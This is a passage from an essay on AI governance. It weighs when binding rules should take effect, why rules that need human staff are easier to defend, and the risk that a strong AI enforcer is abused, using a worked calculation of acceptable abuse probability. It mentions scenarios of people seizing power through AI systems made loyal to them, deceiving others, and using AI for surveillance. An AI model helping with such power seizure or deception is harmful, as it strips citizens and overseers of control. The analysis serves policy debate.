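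A law passed early may miss risks that nobody understands yet, as Amodei said of 2023 and 2024. A trigger like those O'Keefe and Frazier propose can partly help. For example, the law could take effect once AI systems make more than a given share of decisions in an industry. But a later legislature that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could repeal the law before that condition is met.

Rules that keep the government dependent on people are easier to defend later. If the law requires human soldiers, tax inspectors and judges, they can defend it by refusing to cooperate. A monthly payment to everyone may make people richer, but it gives them nothing to withhold. An advisor whose principal worries about losing influence should therefore prefer rules that require human staff. These rules will also be more expensive, since a rival state with automated offices may govern more cheaply.

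How urgent binding rules are depends on who the principal is. Greenblatt expects that, if alignment is solved, at least some people will keep control through ownership. He thinks they could keep everyone else alive at little cost, but he doesn't think the typical person should find this reassuring. A worker's advisor should press for rules soon. A large shareholder's advisor may see less hurry, although shares are valuable only while courts enforce the owner's rights, and a shareholder with no other influence over the state has to hope that it keeps enforcing them.

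### The danger of a strong enforcer

A body strong enough to bind every company or state might use that power for other purposes. For example, an AI system that can detect unauthorised data centres could probably also detect opposition parties. Mowshowitz points out that dictators have always had to worry about rebellion and keep people alive and able to work and fight. A government with automated police and weapons would have much less to worry about. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against them.

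Although Greenblatt doubts the larger thesis, he thinks it plausible, or even likely, that some people will try to seize power by making AI systems loyal to themselves, and that they may deceive others or deny them access to advisors. An agency that supervises every advanced AI system would be a very convenient place to do this.

A loyal advisor has to include the risk of abuse when it estimates the rule's value. In the ten-firm example, a universal rule brings each firm 12. If an abusive enforcer would cost each firm 100, the rule is worth having only if the chance of abuse is below about 11 per cent. A principal that would lose 50 without a rule can accept a chance of up to about 55 per cent. People who disagree about a global authority may therefore agree about how dangerous it would be and differ only about how bad things would get without it.

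The drafters can lower the risk by giving the enforcer less power. One body could inspect and publish its findings while the members decide on penalties, so no one controls both. The enforcer could also be subject to its own rule and be required to have people, rather than AI, decide whether to search, fine or close a company. People can refuse an unlawful order or tell a newspaper about it. But inspectors who rely less on AI will probably catch fewer cheats, and members that have to agree on a penalty may never impose one.

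The enforcer's powers could also expire after, say, five years unless the members renewed them. This protects well against abuse as long as the people voting on renewal can still affect the outcome. But if citizens are losing their leverage, they may need the rule most when it comes up for renewal, and by then AI companies may provide most of the government's revenue. A permanent rule avoids that vote but leaves people with no easy way to remove an enforcer that has turned against them.
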